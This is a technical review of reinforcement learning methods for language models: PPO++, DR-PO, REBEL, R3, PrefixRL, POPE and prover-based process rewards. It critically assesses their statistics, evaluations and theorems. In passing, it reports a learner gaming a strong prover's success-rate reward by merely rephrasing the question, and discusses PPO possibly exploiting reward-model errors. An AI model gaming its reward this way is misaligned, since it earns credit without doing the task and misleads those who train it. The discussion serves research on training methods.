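PPO++ leads PPO by 0.76 percentage points. The test set has about 6,550 posts, so the standard error of PPO's win rate is

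$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5425\times 0.4575}{6550}}\approx 0.0062,$$

or 0.62 points. If the two win rates are independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.87 points and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.9 to +2.5. The lead is smaller than one standard error.

Both models summarised the same posts and were compared with the same human summaries, so their win rates are not quite independent. This makes the comparison more precise, but the correlation between their results would have to be about 0.8 for the lead to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The single-sample win rates therefore give little reason to prefer PPO++ to PPO.

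AggreVaTeD scored 5.3 points below PPO, a gap of about six standard errors, which is far too large to be explained by the choice of test posts. AggreVaTeD beat its guide by 4.7 points, which its theory allows, but PPO beat the guide by ten without using the guide's text. If the guide is the SFT model, having it finish the learner's summaries seems to lower performance in this experiment.

These calculations account only for variation from the choice of posts. Each method had a single training run, and a second run of PPO could easily give a different result. On film reviews in the 2022 benchmark, the standard deviation between PPO runs was 0.012 with a KL penalty and 0.061 without one, so the variation depends heavily on the settings. The November experiment doesn't show how large this variation is for summaries.

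The judge is another weak point. It preferred pretrained GPT-J's summary to the human one 44.12 per cent of the time, and the SFT model's 44.29 per cent. Yet the SFT model scored more than four points higher on the reward model, over ten times the difference between SFT and PPO. It also scored higher on ROUGE-1, the share of words in common with the reference summary, by 0.34 to 0.27. A judge that misses this difference may not be reliable on the much smaller one between PPO and PPO++. Its prompt told it to judge the quality of two summaries but named no criteria. For the 2024 experiments, Chang and colleagues switched to GPT-4 and told it to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence.

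The printed samples include errors that a judge should catch. One post is about a man who suspects his wife's friend Julie of stealing, and mentions that Julie has no other close friends in town. The PPO++ summary attributes this to the wife. AggreVaTeD's summary has the couple losing $120 in two weeks, a figure that appears nowhere in the post. PPO's summary is clumsy but accurate. We can't infer the averages from one post, but a judge that writes only one sentence comparing each pair could easily miss errors like these.

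With best-of-8 sampling, PPO++'s lead over PPO grows to 2.8 points, about three standard errors. This is the strongest result for PPO++ on this task. The lead plausibly grows because PPO++ produces more varied summaries, so there is more to gain by choosing among them.

But the perplexities reported with this result are strange. Perplexity here depends only on the model and the human summaries, so it shouldn't change with the number of summaries the model writes at test time. The SFT model's perplexity is 14.09 in both rows, but PPO++'s falls from 14.53 to 13.42 and AggreVaTeD's from 14.69 to 13.53. The best-of-8 rows may come from different checkpoints, or perplexity may have been measured differently.

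The rewards raise the same suspicion. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the rewards are normally distributed, the gain of 0.41 for PPO++ implies a standard deviation of 0.29 among its summaries of a post, compared with 0.21 for the SFT model and 0.13 for PPO. Training against a reward normally makes a model's output less varied, so it would be unusual for PPO++ to be more varied than the model it started from. Until someone repeats the comparison with matching checkpoints, the 2.8 points could be due to a better checkpoint as much as a better method.

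PPO++ has a more consistent advantage in how little it drifts from the SFT model for a given reward. At the end of training, it had a slightly higher reward than PPO and lower perplexity on both measures. Chang and colleagues also compared five checkpoints per method, from iterations 20 to 100, with the same coefficients for all. PPO++ mostly matched or exceeded PPO's reward at lower perplexity, and some of its checkpoints did so with a smaller KL divergence from the SFT model. One would hope for this result from openings that resemble the SFT model's own text. However, each method's checkpoints all come from one run, so their agreement is weak evidence that a second run would show the same thing.

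## The 2024 experiments with restarts from human-written text

PPO++ beat PPO by less than one percentage point on the TL;DR summarisation task when each model wrote a single summary per post. In 2024, Chang and colleagues returned to the task with DR-PO, in which the learner starts from partway through human-written summaries and writes the rest. DR-PO beat PPO by almost eight points.

These experiments trained Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model. Supervised training on about 117,000 human-written summaries produced the SFT model. A reward model of the same size was trained on human comparisons of summaries, and it picked the preferred summary in 66 per cent of test pairs. PPO and DR-PO had the same listed settings, except that only DR-PO used the openings of human-written summaries.

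The comparison also included DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the learner directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones on 600 test posts, and the results cover three seeds.

| Method | Win rate | Reward | KL from SFT model | ROUGE-1 |
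|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6 ± 0.2% | −0.51 ± 0.04 | – | 32.2 ± 1.0 |
| DPO | 52.6 ± 0.4% | – | 37.3 ± 2.0 | 30.0 ± 3.2 |
| PPO | 62.3 ± 2.5% | 1.17 ± 0.13 | 16.3 ± 1.5 | 33.7 ± 2.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2 ± 1.7% | 1.52 ± 0.09 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 33.7 ± 1.8 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, the lead of 7.9 points has a standard error of about 1.7. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 3 to 13 points, but excludes zero. The choice of test posts adds a standard error of about two points to each win rate. However, the SFT model's spread of 0.2 points is about one summary in 600, so GPT-4 almost certainly judged the same posts each time. An unusually easy set would therefore have raised both methods' win rates.

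This experiment is the best evidence against PPO in this line of work. Unlike the 2023 summarisation experiment, it used three seeds and a judge with explicit criteria, and the higher win rate came with a higher reward at about the same distance from the SFT model.

Both methods maximise the reward minus 0.05 times the KL divergence. Using the averages in the table, this is 0.35 for PPO and 0.68 for DR-PO, so PPO optimised its own objective less well than DR-PO did. If PPO had done worse because it exploited errors in the reward model, one would expect it to have a high reward and a low win rate.

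### Varying the share of restarts

Chang and colleagues then varied the share of training summaries that start from a human opening, with one seed per setting.

| Share of restarts | Win rate | Reward | KL from SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (PPO) | 60.7% | 1.14 | 15.1 |
| 25% | 61.7% | 1.28 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 66.5% | 1.28 | 15.6 |
| 75% | 64.3% | 1.25 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 68.5% | 1.47 | 16.7 |

They write that any amount of restarting leads to a higher win rate than PPO. That is true of these five runs, but the lead at 25 per cent is one point, and the standard error of a difference between two such win rates is up to 2.8 points, before counting variation between seeds. The dip at 75 per cent is too small to interpret for the same reason.

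A straight line fitted to all five win rates rises by about 7 percentage points from no restarts to all restarts, which is two to three standard errors, depending on how much variation one assumes between seeds. The experiment therefore supports a rough upward trend, but it doesn't establish which share of restarts is best or whether a small share helps.

The trend is a little surprising, since learning to search began as a remedy for training on correct prefixes. But DR-PO's learner still encounters its own mistakes during training, because many of the human openings are only a few tokens long and the learner then continues from its own output.

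### News articles and dialogue

To check for overfitting to Reddit posts, Chang and colleagues ran the TL;DR models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset without further training. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summary to the reference for 12.0 per cent of articles, compared with 8.5 per cent for PPO and 6.0 per cent for DPO. A model with supervised training on the news dataset scored 10.5 per cent.

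DR-PO's lead over PPO would be two standard errors if the test used 600 articles, but barely more than one if it used 200. It probably used 200, because all four win rates are multiples of half a point. Any win rate from 200 articles would be, but four out of four would be something of a coincidence with 600. The difference in ROUGE-1 is larger, 29.5 for DR-PO against 23.6 for PPO, and there is no sign that the restarts made the learner worse at summarising other kinds of text. But all the models did poorly at this task, each losing to the reference about nine times in ten.

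The other task used Anthropic's HH dataset, where the model has to reply to a dialogue helpfully and harmlessly. Chang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, again with three seeds. They report that DR-PO did better than PPO, and that both gained more than SFT and DPO when the model grew from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

These runs are the only evidence that DR-PO's advantage holds beyond summarisation and for a model larger than 2.8 billion parameters. They are also the least documented, because the win rates appear only in a chart, without rewards or KL divergences, and the published hyperparameters cover only the summarisation tasks.

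### What the human openings change

DR-PO differs from PPO in several ways. The most obvious is that its human-written openings may be better than the learner's. They clearly are at the start of training, when GPT-4 prefers the human summary to the SFT model's 68 per cent of the time. By the end, even plain PPO's summaries beat the human ones 62 per cent of the time. If the human openings helped only by being better than the learner's, most of the benefit would have to come early in training.

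*The Role of Dataset Reset in Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, 2024), a talk abstract that calls the method DR-PG, gives a related explanation: partial texts from the preference data are more relevant to what people prefer. This doesn't quite fit the TL;DR experiment, because its restarts came from the reference summaries, a separate dataset without preference labels.

The learner also writes only about half of each summary, so fewer tokens could have affected the score, and they are closer to the end. With the listed decay factor of 0.95, generalised advantage estimation passes 60 per cent of any difference between the final score and its predicted value to a token ten places earlier, but only 21 per cent to one thirty places earlier. DR-PO still did better even though it trains on only about half as much text per batch.

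A third possibility is that the openings add variety, as Chang and colleagues had argued for PPO++. Variety may matter more than usual here because the listed sampling temperature is 0.1. Lower temperatures make a model pick less probable tokens less often. At 0.1, a token that would be twice as likely as another at temperature 1 comes up about a thousand times as often.

If this value also applied during training, as the settings imply, PPO nearly always wrote the most probable summary and had few alternatives to learn from. Human-written openings would break that pattern regardless of their quality. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained at a temperature of 0.7, where the same token comes up only 2.7 times as often. Cornell-RL forked their TL;DR codebase for DR-PO. A PPO run at 0.7 would show how much of the gap comes from the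 temperature.

DR-PO and PPO have access to the same human summaries, since PPO starts from an SFT model that has already trained on them. One could still object that DR-PO gets more help from people, because it uses the summaries throughout reinforcement learning. PPO's learner trained on each summary only once, before reinforcement learning began.

A fairer control would be PPO with a supervised term on those summaries, like the one in the November 2023 experiments. Still, the ROUGE-1 scores offer some support for the reply. If DR-PO had gained from further imitation, its summaries should share more words with the human ones than PPO's do, but the overlap is the same.

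Some indirect evidence suggests that human text matters. In 2023, PPO++ began 60 per cent of its summaries with the SFT model's text, which also shortened the learner's part, but it barely beat PPO. DR-PO, which used human text, beat PPO by 5.8 points with 50 per cent restarts and by 3.6 with 75 per cent. This evidence is weak because the two experiments used different models and judges.

A direct test would run DR-PO once with openings from the SFT model, as its theorem assumes, and once with openings from the learner's own earlier summaries. If the learner's openings worked as well as the human-written ones, shorter completions would be enough to explain the gain. Chang and colleagues don't report either experiment.

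Chang and colleagues don't report summary length either, and length affects the win rate. Huang and colleagues found that PPO's summaries were longer than the SFT model's and that longer summaries won more often, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. PPO still beat SFT when they compared summaries of similar length. In an example from Chang and colleagues' paper, GPT-4 picked DR-PO's summary over the human one, and its stated reason was that DR-PO's was more detailed and the human one too abbreviated. If DR-PO's summaries were slightly longer than PPO's, some of the 7.9 points could come from that.

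### A stronger PPO baseline

No other group appears to have published a rerun of DR-PO or PPO++. The closest is *REBEL* (2024), from an overlapping group. Its algorithm, also called REBEL, has the learner write two answers to each prompt and fits the change in their relative probability to the difference in their rewards. The paper's PPO baseline for Pythia 2.8B has the same listed settings, judge prompt and number of test posts as the PPO baseline in the DR-PO experiment, but different SFT and reward models.

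| Experiment | SFT | DPO | PPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-PO | 31.6% | 52.6% | 62.3 ± 2.5% | 70.2 ± 1.7% |
| REBEL | 28.2% | 53.7% | 67.4 ± 1.3% | 70.2 ± 1.3% |

PPO gained 39 points over its SFT model in the REBEL experiment. In the DR-PO experiment, PPO gained 31 points and DR-PO gained 39. Plain PPO can therefore improve a model of this size about as much as DR-PO did, at least with a different reward model.

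Training length may explain part of the difference. Both papers list one training epoch, but the learning curves in *REBEL* cover 2,000 batches of 512, or nearly nine passes through the posts. Huang and colleagues trained for about as long. PPO's KL divergence in the REBEL experiment was also much higher, 27.2 compared with 16.3, as one would expect from longer training.

It is unclear how long the DR-PO runs lasted, because their settings list one epoch but the description of the restart-share experiment mentions two. If PPO stopped after one or two epochs, human-written openings may have sped up learning without raising the level that PPO would eventually reach. Learning curves for both methods over nine epochs would show whether they end at the same level.

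*REBEL* does not use DR-PO as a baseline and mentions restarts only as future work. Comparing the two methods would not need much new code. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) built on the REBEL code and still used the TL;DR data, Pythia models and a 53-token limit.

Repeating the TL;DR experiment with a larger model would be especially useful because the baselines are stronger. For Pythia 6.9B, *REBEL* reports win rates of 77.6 per cent for PPO and 78.1 per cent for its own algorithm. RLOO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt and needs no value network, reached 77.9 per cent. The PPO and RLOO figures come from earlier papers, so small differences mean little, but DR-PO would have less room to improve on any of these methods than it had at 2.8 billion parameters.

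No human judges took part in the evaluation, and people might judge the summaries differently from GPT-4. Chang and colleagues include two further DR-PO summaries of test posts, and both are little more than the post's title. One post describes a school principal who cancels meetings and threatens to fire teachers who take personal days. The summary leaves all this out and repeats the title with two words changed.

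The summarisation results also provide little evidence about long answers, because a TL;DR summary has at most 53 tokens. In an answer of several thousand tokens, a short opening may leave the task almost as hard as before, while a long one may solve most of it for the learner.

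## Guide roll-ins on hard reasoning problems

According to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now the standard way to improve reasoning. The answers are longer than in summarisation, often with thousands of tokens of working, and a program grades them instead of a reward model. The program gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A poor summary still gets a score that PPO can learn from, but on a hard mathematics problem the learner may never receive a 1.

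One remedy is to have another source write the start of the solution and let the learner complete it. Only the learner's tokens enter the loss, as in PPO++ and DR-PO. Some researchers who used this remedy knew of DR-PO, while others arrived at it independently of DR-PO.

### When all eight attempts fail

A common algorithm for this training is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no value network. It samples a group of $n$ answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

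$$\hat A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j.$$

Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$.

Suppose a problem depends on a lemma that the learner produces once in a thousand attempts. If all the attempts in a group of eight are wrong, the average reward and every advantage are 0, so the learner gets no update from the problem. Only about 0.8% of groups contain a correct answer, so the learner would need about 125 groups on average to get any signal.

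Now suppose the learner starts with a correct solution up to and including the lemma, and succeeds one time in four from there. A typical group has two correct completions, each with an advantage of +0.75, and six wrong ones, each with −0.25. About 90% of groups contain both correct and wrong completions and so produce an update.

A prefix can also be too long. If only some arithmetic is left, all eight completions are correct and the advantages are all zero again. The variance of the reward at success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. *Max Out GRPO Signal* cites earlier work that also puts the best success rate near 50%, and its method adapts the prefix length to get more signal from hard problems.

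PPO's value network would not solve the problem. After enough failures it predicts 0 everywhere, and the advantages are again close to zero.

### A curriculum that runs backwards

Xi, Chen and colleagues introduced R3 in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (February 2024), two months before DR-PO appeared. R3 first gives the learner most of a correct solution to each problem and has it write only the end. The starting point then moves back in stages until the learner begins from the problem alone. At each stage the learner already knows how to do most of what remains, so the time to learn a chain of $N$ steps should grow in proportion to $N$, rather than exponentially as in blind search.

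The strict order worked only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and scores dropped sharply when the starting point changed. The final version of R3 trains on all the starting points together, typically five or six per solution. With Llama2-7B, it beat PPO starting from the bare problem by an average of 4.1 points over eight reasoning tasks, and supervised training by 5.4. The reinforcement learning scores are the best from each training run, so they are all somewhat inflated.

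When R3 mixes its starting points, it is close to DR-PO with an answer checker in place of the reward model. Like DR-PO, it uses PPO and a KL penalty. But Xi and colleagues arrived at it differently. They name Kakade and Langford's restarts as an inspiration, along with later work on learning from demonstrations, including a program that learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single demonstration. They do not list RLGF or learning to search among their inspirations.

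### PrefixRL: reusing a lucky solution

PrefixRL, from January 2026, gets its prefixes from the learner's own starting model. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, point out that earlier training runs have often already spent computation on the same hard problems, and that a few of those attempts succeeded. Their procedure is as follows:

1. The base model attempts each problem until it gets the right answer, and the researchers keep that one solution.
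2. They cut the solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. Each piece, added to the problem, makes a prefixed problem.
3. The learner trains on 3,000 prefixed and 1,000 bare problems, with eight attempts at a time.
4. The loss leaves out the prefix tokens.

In PPO++ terms, the guide's share $\beta$ is 0.75, and the guide is the base model restricted to its rare successful attempts.

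The 1,000 problems come from mathematics competitions. The main learner, Llama 3.1 8B after supervised training on long reasoning, had solved none of them in 512 attempts at each. Setlur and colleagues cut the solutions at points from which the base model had a reasonable chance of finishing. On five problems they examined closely, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a decisive step, such as the mention of a useful lemma, and then jumped. Cutting each solution in three places makes it more likely that at least one prefix includes that step.

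Training on whole expert answers makes the learner more likely to write the expert's words. A guide roll-in starts from those words but trains the learner only on what it writes next. This difference matters here because the stored solutions are very improbable under the learner. When Setlur and colleagues trained on them directly, using weights to correct for the mismatch, the gradients became noisy and the reward collapsed.

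PrefixRL has the clearest ties to the older work. It cites DR-PO, SEARN and an earlier learning-to-search paper by Daumé and Marcu, and its main proof adapts the one for DR-PO. It does not cite RLGF, although RLGF's PPO++ algorithm had already mixed openings written by the learner's starting model with ordinary samples.

### What the PrefixRL theorems cover

With $y^x$ for the stored solution to problem $x$, and $h$ for the number of its tokens in the prefix, the objective is

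$$\max_\pi\;\sum_{(x,h)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y^x_{1:h})}[r]\;+\;\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r].$$

Adding the first sum to the objective does not, at the optimum, lower the second sum, which is the score that matters. The consistency theorem shows that every policy that maximises the whole objective also maximises the score on bare problems. The theorem assumes that all stored solutions are correct and that some policy in the learner's class would write every one of them with certainty. That policy gets a perfect score on every prefixed and every bare problem, so any other policy that maximises the objective must do so too.

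The theorem shows only that the prefixes do no harm once training is perfect, not that they help during training. The same argument works with any exercises in place of the prefixed problems, including simple sums, as long as a single policy could solve them alongside the bare problems. The theorem also requires the objective to include the bare problems. Without them, a learner could complete every prefix and still be unable to solve a problem from the start.

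A second theorem concerns speed. For a version with natural policy gradient, it bounds the learner's shortfall on bare problems by

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that writes the stored solutions, $\pi^0$ the base model, $T$ the number of updates and $N$ the number of completions per update. $|\mathcal F|$ counts the value functions one could fit, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. DR-PO's coverage ratios have disappeared, because the prefixes come from the very policy that the theorem compares the learner with. The KL term is also modest. If no problem took more than $R$ attempts, it is at most about $\log R$, or 9.2 for 10,000 attempts.

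Setlur and colleagues use a simple problem to show how large the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning can be. The learner must guess a secret code of $H$ binary digits and is rewarded only for getting the whole code right. The problem is much like the tree of two-way forks that illustrated the argument by Sun and colleagues. For 20 digits and 10,000 attempts, they prove that ordinary training has an expected score of at most about 2%. With prefixes of the code, the learner can start with the last digit and work backwards, as in R3. The proposition in the main text states the gap with $e^{-H}$, but the proof supports only a power of two in its place.

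This comparison favors PrefixRL because the stored solution is the secret code, so a learner that copied it would be right immediately. A base model that guessed digits would need about a million attempts to find the code, which is the search that prefixes are supposed to avoid. The proposition therefore measures the value of already having a solution.

The code example also shows an apparent error in the bound. The proof needs the sum of the advantages over all positions in the answer but uses their average. For a ten-digit code, a learner that guesses falls short by almost 1, while the average advantage of a correct digit is only about 0.1. If the missing factor of $H$ is restored, the number of completions per update grows with the square of the answer's length. This is still far slower than exponential growth, so the contrast with ordinary training still holds.

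### The gains and the baseline

The strongest baseline was supervised training on the same stored solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward as this baseline with half the computation, including what was used to find the solutions, and its final reward was more than three times as high. With the Llama model, PrefixRL led by over 45 points on the bare training problems, which implies roughly 20% for the baseline and 65% for PrefixRL. With Qwen3-4B, it led by 30 points.

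On AIME 2025, which was not in the training set, Setlur and colleagues report a gain of 12%, apparently in percentage points, over the same baseline with equal computation. AIME has 30 problems, so this would mean fewer than four more problems solved. They also report a rise from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME, but the 12% gain is safer to rely on because the paper doesn't name the model that scored 38.2%.

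Three quarters of the problems came partly solved, so the learner wrote less than half as many tokens per batch as in ordinary training, which accounts for part of the saving in computation. The method's lead may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Supervised training on one solution per problem made the model's output much less varied, which left the later reinforcement learning with few alternatives to try. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that many more solutions would ease this but would take more resources up front, so the result is weak evidence about how the method compares with a baseline trained on plenty of data.

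### POPE: a short hint from a human solution

*POPE* ("privileged on-policy exploration"; Qu, Setlur and colleagues, January 2026) takes its prefixes mainly from human solutions, which read very differently from a model's own reasoning. It therefore puts the prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and finish it.

For each problem, they tried solution prefixes of evenly spaced lengths and used the shortest one from which the base model produced a correct answer. If none worked, they used a random piece from the first quarter of the solution. Training used GRPO with equal numbers of guided and unguided problems and eight attempts per problem. The learner, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed all 128 attempts at each hard problem.

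The scores below are percentages. Except in the column for 16 attempts, they are for a single attempt.

| Training | Hard set | Hard set, any of 16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
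| Supervised, whole human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |

The hard set is the training set, so its columns show how much the model learned from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score from 0.6% to 13.6%, so at least some of the problems said to give "no signal" did give some. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, POPE raised the single-attempt score by only two points, but it raised the chance of success in 16 attempts by almost ten.

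Guidance made a much bigger difference when the training set also included easy problems. Without guidance, adding 1,000 easy problems cut the hard-set score to 2.2%, compared with 14.0% with POPE. Qu and colleagues call the drop ray interference, meaning that updates favour problems where the learner already earns rewards, and learning on the hard ones suffers. However, the same two runs differ by only 0.1 points on AIME and by 3.4 on HMMT, a harder competition. The table lists no variation between runs, so I would not read much into gaps of a few points.

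Supervised training on complete human solutions made the model worse at both competitions than it was before any training. In this case, the human solutions were much more useful as starting points than as examples to imitate.

POPE cites DR-PO for the view that training should restart from many different positions, but reports that a single fixed prefix per problem was enough. It describes guidance as a "roll-in policy" and cites Kakade and Langford, but not RLGF or the learning-to-search papers.

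### The need for existing solutions

A drawback of guide roll-ins is that they need an existing solution to each problem. PrefixRL gets one by sampling until an attempt succeeds. If that takes 1,000 attempts per problem on average, 1,000 problems need a million. By the paper's accounting, an attempt without a training step uses a quarter of the compute of one with a training step, so the million attempts would use as much compute as 250,000 training attempts of the same length. The main run made about 410,000 training attempts (400 updates on 128 problems, with eight attempts at each). Sampling therefore takes a lot of compute up front, and the method looks best when earlier runs have already produced the solutions.

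Sampling also fails if the model's chance of success is effectively zero, but prefixes from another model may then help. Setlur and colleagues trained Llama with prefixes from Qwen, and these worked about as well as Llama's own. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less, and they took more sampling to collect because Llama solved the problems less often.

Qu and colleagues note that human solutions exist for most problems in the usual training sets. The objection is therefore mild for contest mathematics, but it is serious for problems that nobody has solved. Qu and colleagues also expect that a hint won't be enough when the model lacks the knowledge to continue from it, and suggest that such cases may need training on the solution itself.

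### From the prefixed problem to the bare one

The learner gets no prefix when it is used after training, and the mathematics does not guarantee that training it to finish solutions will help it start them. Setlur and colleagues tested this by training only on prefixed problems. Accuracy rose first at prefix lengths close to those in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems with no prefix. They call this back-generalization and say their theory does not explain it. It was slower when all the training prefixes were very long, and it was still weak after 800 updates when the long prefixes also came from a different model family.

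The usual training mixture includes problems without prefixes, and training on these can amplify a small transfer from the prefixed problems. When the model solves an unprefixed problem only one time in a thousand, that problem almost never produces an update. If practice on prefixes raises the success rate to 5%, about a third of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer, and ordinary GRPO can then raise the rate further.

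Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer from guided to unguided problems to overlap in the states the learner visits. Reasoning models often go back and redo earlier steps, so a learner that starts from a partial solution still passes through states it could have reached without one. To test this explanation, they told the learner not to repeat or refer to anything in the partial solution. It did better on the guided problems and worse on the unguided ones, as the explanation predicts.

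Overlap alone may not be enough, because PrefixRL also changed how the learner begins. On one problem, most prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the completions did too. During training the learner gradually dropped the theorem in favour of an approach it had used less than 2% of the time, and its attempts at the problem without a prefix changed in the same way. The learner was evidently not just memorising the prefix, though this conclusion is based on keyword counts for only two problems.

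*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against using prefixes. It cites DAgger to argue that they put the learner in states it may be unable to reach alone. In its tests, a prefix method called Prefix-RFT scored below GRPO, averaging 25.5% against 27.9% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 31.5% against 31.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model. This is not a fair test of PrefixRL, because Prefix-RFT also trains on the expert's tokens. The paper's own method gives the solution to a teacher model and lets the learner choose only among next tokens that both models rank highly. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 4.1 points more than GRPO. The paper cites PrefixRL and POPE but not DR-PO or RLGF.

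Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, make the objection more precise. They start from PrefixRL, POPE and similar methods, and argue that these maximise the score on the guided prompt, which is a different objective from the score on the bare one. Leaving the prefix out of the loss does not change this, because the learner's tokens still depend on it. Their correction multiplies each token's advantage by

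$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid g(x),\,y_{<t})},$$

where $g(x)$ is the problem with its hint. A completion that was likely only because of the hint then earns little credit. In the example with the lemma, where the success rate is 0.001 without the prefix and 0.25 with it, the exact form of the correction for whole answers multiplies the credit for successes by 0.004 on average and the penalty for failures by 1.33.

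That has an awkward consequence. Exact correction gives the same average update as sampling from the bare prompt, and on a hard problem that update is tiny. Correction can make the estimate less noisy, but it can't make the true gradient larger. PrefixRL and POPE get a strong signal because they follow a different gradient, and they rely on transfer for it to be useful. (The practical version of the correction works token by token with clipping, so it is not exact either.)

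In the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, the corrected method beat GRPO by an average of 3.9 points on standard mathematics benchmarks. With models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, guided training without the correction did worse than plain GRPO, and they conclude that transfer depends on the model's capacity. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the learners in PrefixRL and POPE write long solutions and often return to earlier steps, and the overlap account depends on that habit. Training a small model to reason at length before giving it prefixes would help separate the effect of size from the effect of this habit.

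## Guide roll-outs for scoring steps and training agents

PrefixRL and POPE take the start of a solution from elsewhere and have the learner finish it. AggreVaTe does the reverse, with the guide finishing what the learner starts. Later work uses the guide's completions in two ways. On reasoning problems, they mostly serve to score steps, because a step is probably good if the guide succeeds more often after it. For agents, which work through a task over many turns by running commands and reading the results, the learner can also be trained to copy what the guide did.

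### Progress under a second policy

If a program checks only the final answer, every step of a failed solution gets the same blame. A process reward model scores each step separately. Paying people to judge steps is expensive, so several groups produced the scores automatically. They had the learner complete each partial solution several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. According to Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, such models had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 or 2 per cent over models that score the whole answer. (Setlur later led the work on PrefixRL.)

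Part of the trouble is that a raw success rate mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the position before it. A step that lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 gets a higher score than one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. Setlur and colleagues therefore score the change, which is the step's advantage. They also have a different policy write the completions. They call this policy the prover, written $\mu$, and it is a guide in AggreVaTe's sense. The update then weights each step, here a line of working, by

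$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the learner's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ sets the prover's influence.

The prover has to differ from the learner. The learner's own advantage is $Q^{\pi}$ minus an amount that depends only on the state, and subtracting that amount doesn't change the average update. Using the learner as its own prover would therefore only multiply the average update by $1+\alpha$.

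The prover's influence also depends on how the learner receives credit. Each step's advantage is measured from where the previous step ended, so over a whole solution the advantages add up to the final result minus the prover's success rate starting from the problem alone. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with all the rewards that follow it, but here that would cancel the prover's estimates and only the final result would count. The formula above credits each step only with its own progress, as AggreVaTe does. This lets the prover change what the learner learns, but also lets it draw the learner towards steps that only the prover can build on.

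The learner's own term limits this danger, much as it does in LOLS. With $\alpha=1$, the two opposite advantages of "because" in the earlier example would cancel. Setlur and colleagues cite both LOLS and RLGF, and say the main difference is that their prover does not need to be better than the learner.

### Provers that are too weak or too strong

A prover's advantages contain no information if it is so weak that it almost always fails or so strong that it succeeds from almost anywhere, because its success rate barely changes from one step to the next. When Setlur and colleagues used strong provers' raw success rates as the reward, the learner just rephrased the question, which scores well because it doesn't reduce a strong prover's chance of success. Uninformative advantages may also explain why GPT-3 was no better than GPT-2 as a guide for AggreVaTeD.

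One way to get a prover of intermediate strength is to give the learner $K$ attempts and keep the best. If the learner succeeds with probability $p$, this best-of-$K$ policy succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$ when the selection is perfect. Suppose the learner's chance is 0.1 after step A and 0.3 after step B:

| Prover | After step A | After step B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, one attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
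| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The theorem in *Rewarding Progress* generalizes this point. The improvement it guarantees from one update grows with the variance of $A^{\mu}$ over the steps the learner would take, and shrinks when the prover and the learner disagree about which steps are good.

Search experiments, in which a program keeps several partial solutions and extends the most promising ones, are consistent with this. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. Among whole models, the 9-billion model was the best prover for the 2-billion one, and the 27-billion model was the best for the 9-billion one. For the 27-billion model, the 9-billion prover beat the 27-billion prover. Setlur and colleagues call this surprising, but the 27-billion prover was the learner itself, so the benefit may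 come more from using a second policy than from using a weak one.

In reinforcement learning on the MATH dataset, using the prover's scores raised test accuracy by more than 7 points over training on the final result alone, for both the 2-billion and 9-billion models. Training also reached a given accuracy about six times faster. The best prover for both was the 2-billion SFT model, although the learner overtook it within a few updates. In the 2023 summarisation runs, the learner also soon became stronger than AggreVaTeD's guide, but AggreVaTeD performed worse than PPO. An obvious difference is that AggreVaTeD replaces the learner's advantage with the guide's, while the newer method adds the prover's advantage to the learner's.

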